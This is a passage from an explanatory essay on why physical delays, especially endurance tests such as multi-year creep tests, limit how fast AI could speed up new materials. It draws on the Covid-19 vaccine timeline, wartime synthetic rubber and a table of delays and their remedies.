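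The calculation also assumes no new technology, so it describes an economy that makes more of what people already know how to make. That economy could build huge numbers of laboratories, pilot plants and test ovens, and a batch of steel like QuesTek's wouldn't have to wait in line. But if output doubled every year, the economy would grow about fourteenfold during a single creep test of nearly four years. Nearly everything built in that time would have to use materials engineers already trusted, or new ones they had tested less.

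### What the Covid-19 vaccines could and couldn't skip

Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and US regulators authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December. Earlier vaccines had often taken a decade or more to develop. Companies overlapped trials they would normally have run one after another, and began large-scale production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments took on much of the financial risk. The developers also drew on decades of earlier research, so the eleven months exclude most of the discovery work.

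The final trial still had to wait for people to fall ill. Pfizer planned its main analysis for when 164 volunteers had caught Covid-19. Recruiting about 44,000 people brought that date forward, since twice as many volunteers produce cases about twice as fast. But regulators also wanted at least half of the volunteers followed for two months after their last dose, and recruiting more people couldn't shorten that wait. There also hadn't been time to show that the vaccine would keep in an ordinary freezer, so Pfizer shipped it at about −70 °C. US regulators relaxed the temperature requirement in February 2021, once Pfizer had the measurements.

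Likewise, testing more samples at once speeds up some materials tests but not others. Testing 1,000 batteries instead of ten will reveal a rare defect much sooner, but it won't shorten the wait to see how a battery changes over eight years.

Synthetic rubber is a closer precedent for scaling up. Denain and Rivière estimate that US output grew 4.65-fold a year during the Second World War, yet building the industry from almost nothing took four years. German chemists had developed the main type of rubber more than ten years earlier, so most of that time went into building plants and obtaining supplies.

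### Working out what a project would need

Forecasts of fast progress often describe the AI in detail but say little about what it would build. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) call for detailed studies of how hard it would be to develop particular technologies, such as molecular nanotechnology or a Dyson sphere (a vast array of solar collectors around a star). Engineers have long sketched such projects, but Denain and Ho want the sketches to include explicit assumptions about AI, for example that there are many AIs that match human experts and work either at human speed or a hundred times faster. They know of only one public example, a study in which Binder designed a simple solar power system for robots to build and found that it could double in weeks.

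Denain and Ho respond to the common objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. They argue that if a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build something in a few years, smarter ones could as well. If a study found that the expert-level AIs would fail, a smarter AI might still succeed, but the study would show which steps it had to find a way around. For a new material, those steps would include each endurance test and its length, which forecasts about research speed rarely list.

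### What could shorten each delay

| Delay | Better thinking | More money and equipment | Different rules or contracts | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a use | A great deal | Somewhat | Somewhat | Very little |
| Scaling up | Fewer failed trials | More pilot plants | Shared facilities | Time to build and run each plant |
| Purity and yield | Faster diagnosis | More production trials | Shared data on defects | Enough units to reveal rare faults |
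| Fit with factories | Designs that suit existing machines | New production lines | Early access to manufacturers' requirements | Time to refit a line |
| Supply of inputs | Designs that avoid scarce elements | New mines and refineries | Faster permits | Time to dig and build |
| Safety approval | Better test plans | Tests in parallel | Reviews that start before testing ends | Enough batches to measure variation |
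| Endurance | Early prediction for familiar kinds of damage | More samples at once | Limited use while tests continue | Slow or unfamiliar damage |

How much the last row matters depends on the product. Suppose a turbine steel needs six years of design, scale-up and approval, then 3.8 years of creep tests. If AI and robots cut the six years to one, the total falls from 9.8 years to 4.8, a speed-up of 2. Now suppose a phone case needs the same six years but only ten weeks of endurance tests. Its total would fall from 6.2 years to 1.2, a speed-up of 5.

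The steelmaker could save more time by starting creep tests on 50 candidates after three months, before anyone knew which was best. If the best one was among the 50, the total would be about four years. Small early samples might not behave like metal from a full-sized furnace. The tests would also be expensive, but an economy with plenty of robots could afford to run all 50 and use only one result.

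Companies can also begin with uses where failure has minor consequences. Musso found that plastics usually started this way. The first use of high-density polyethylene was the hula hoop, and polyurethane foam went into washable teddy bears a year before furniture. Manufacturers learned from these early uses how to process the material and how it failed. A new turbine steel could similarly start in parts that engineers can inspect often and replace easily, so that its years of service would count as part of the test.
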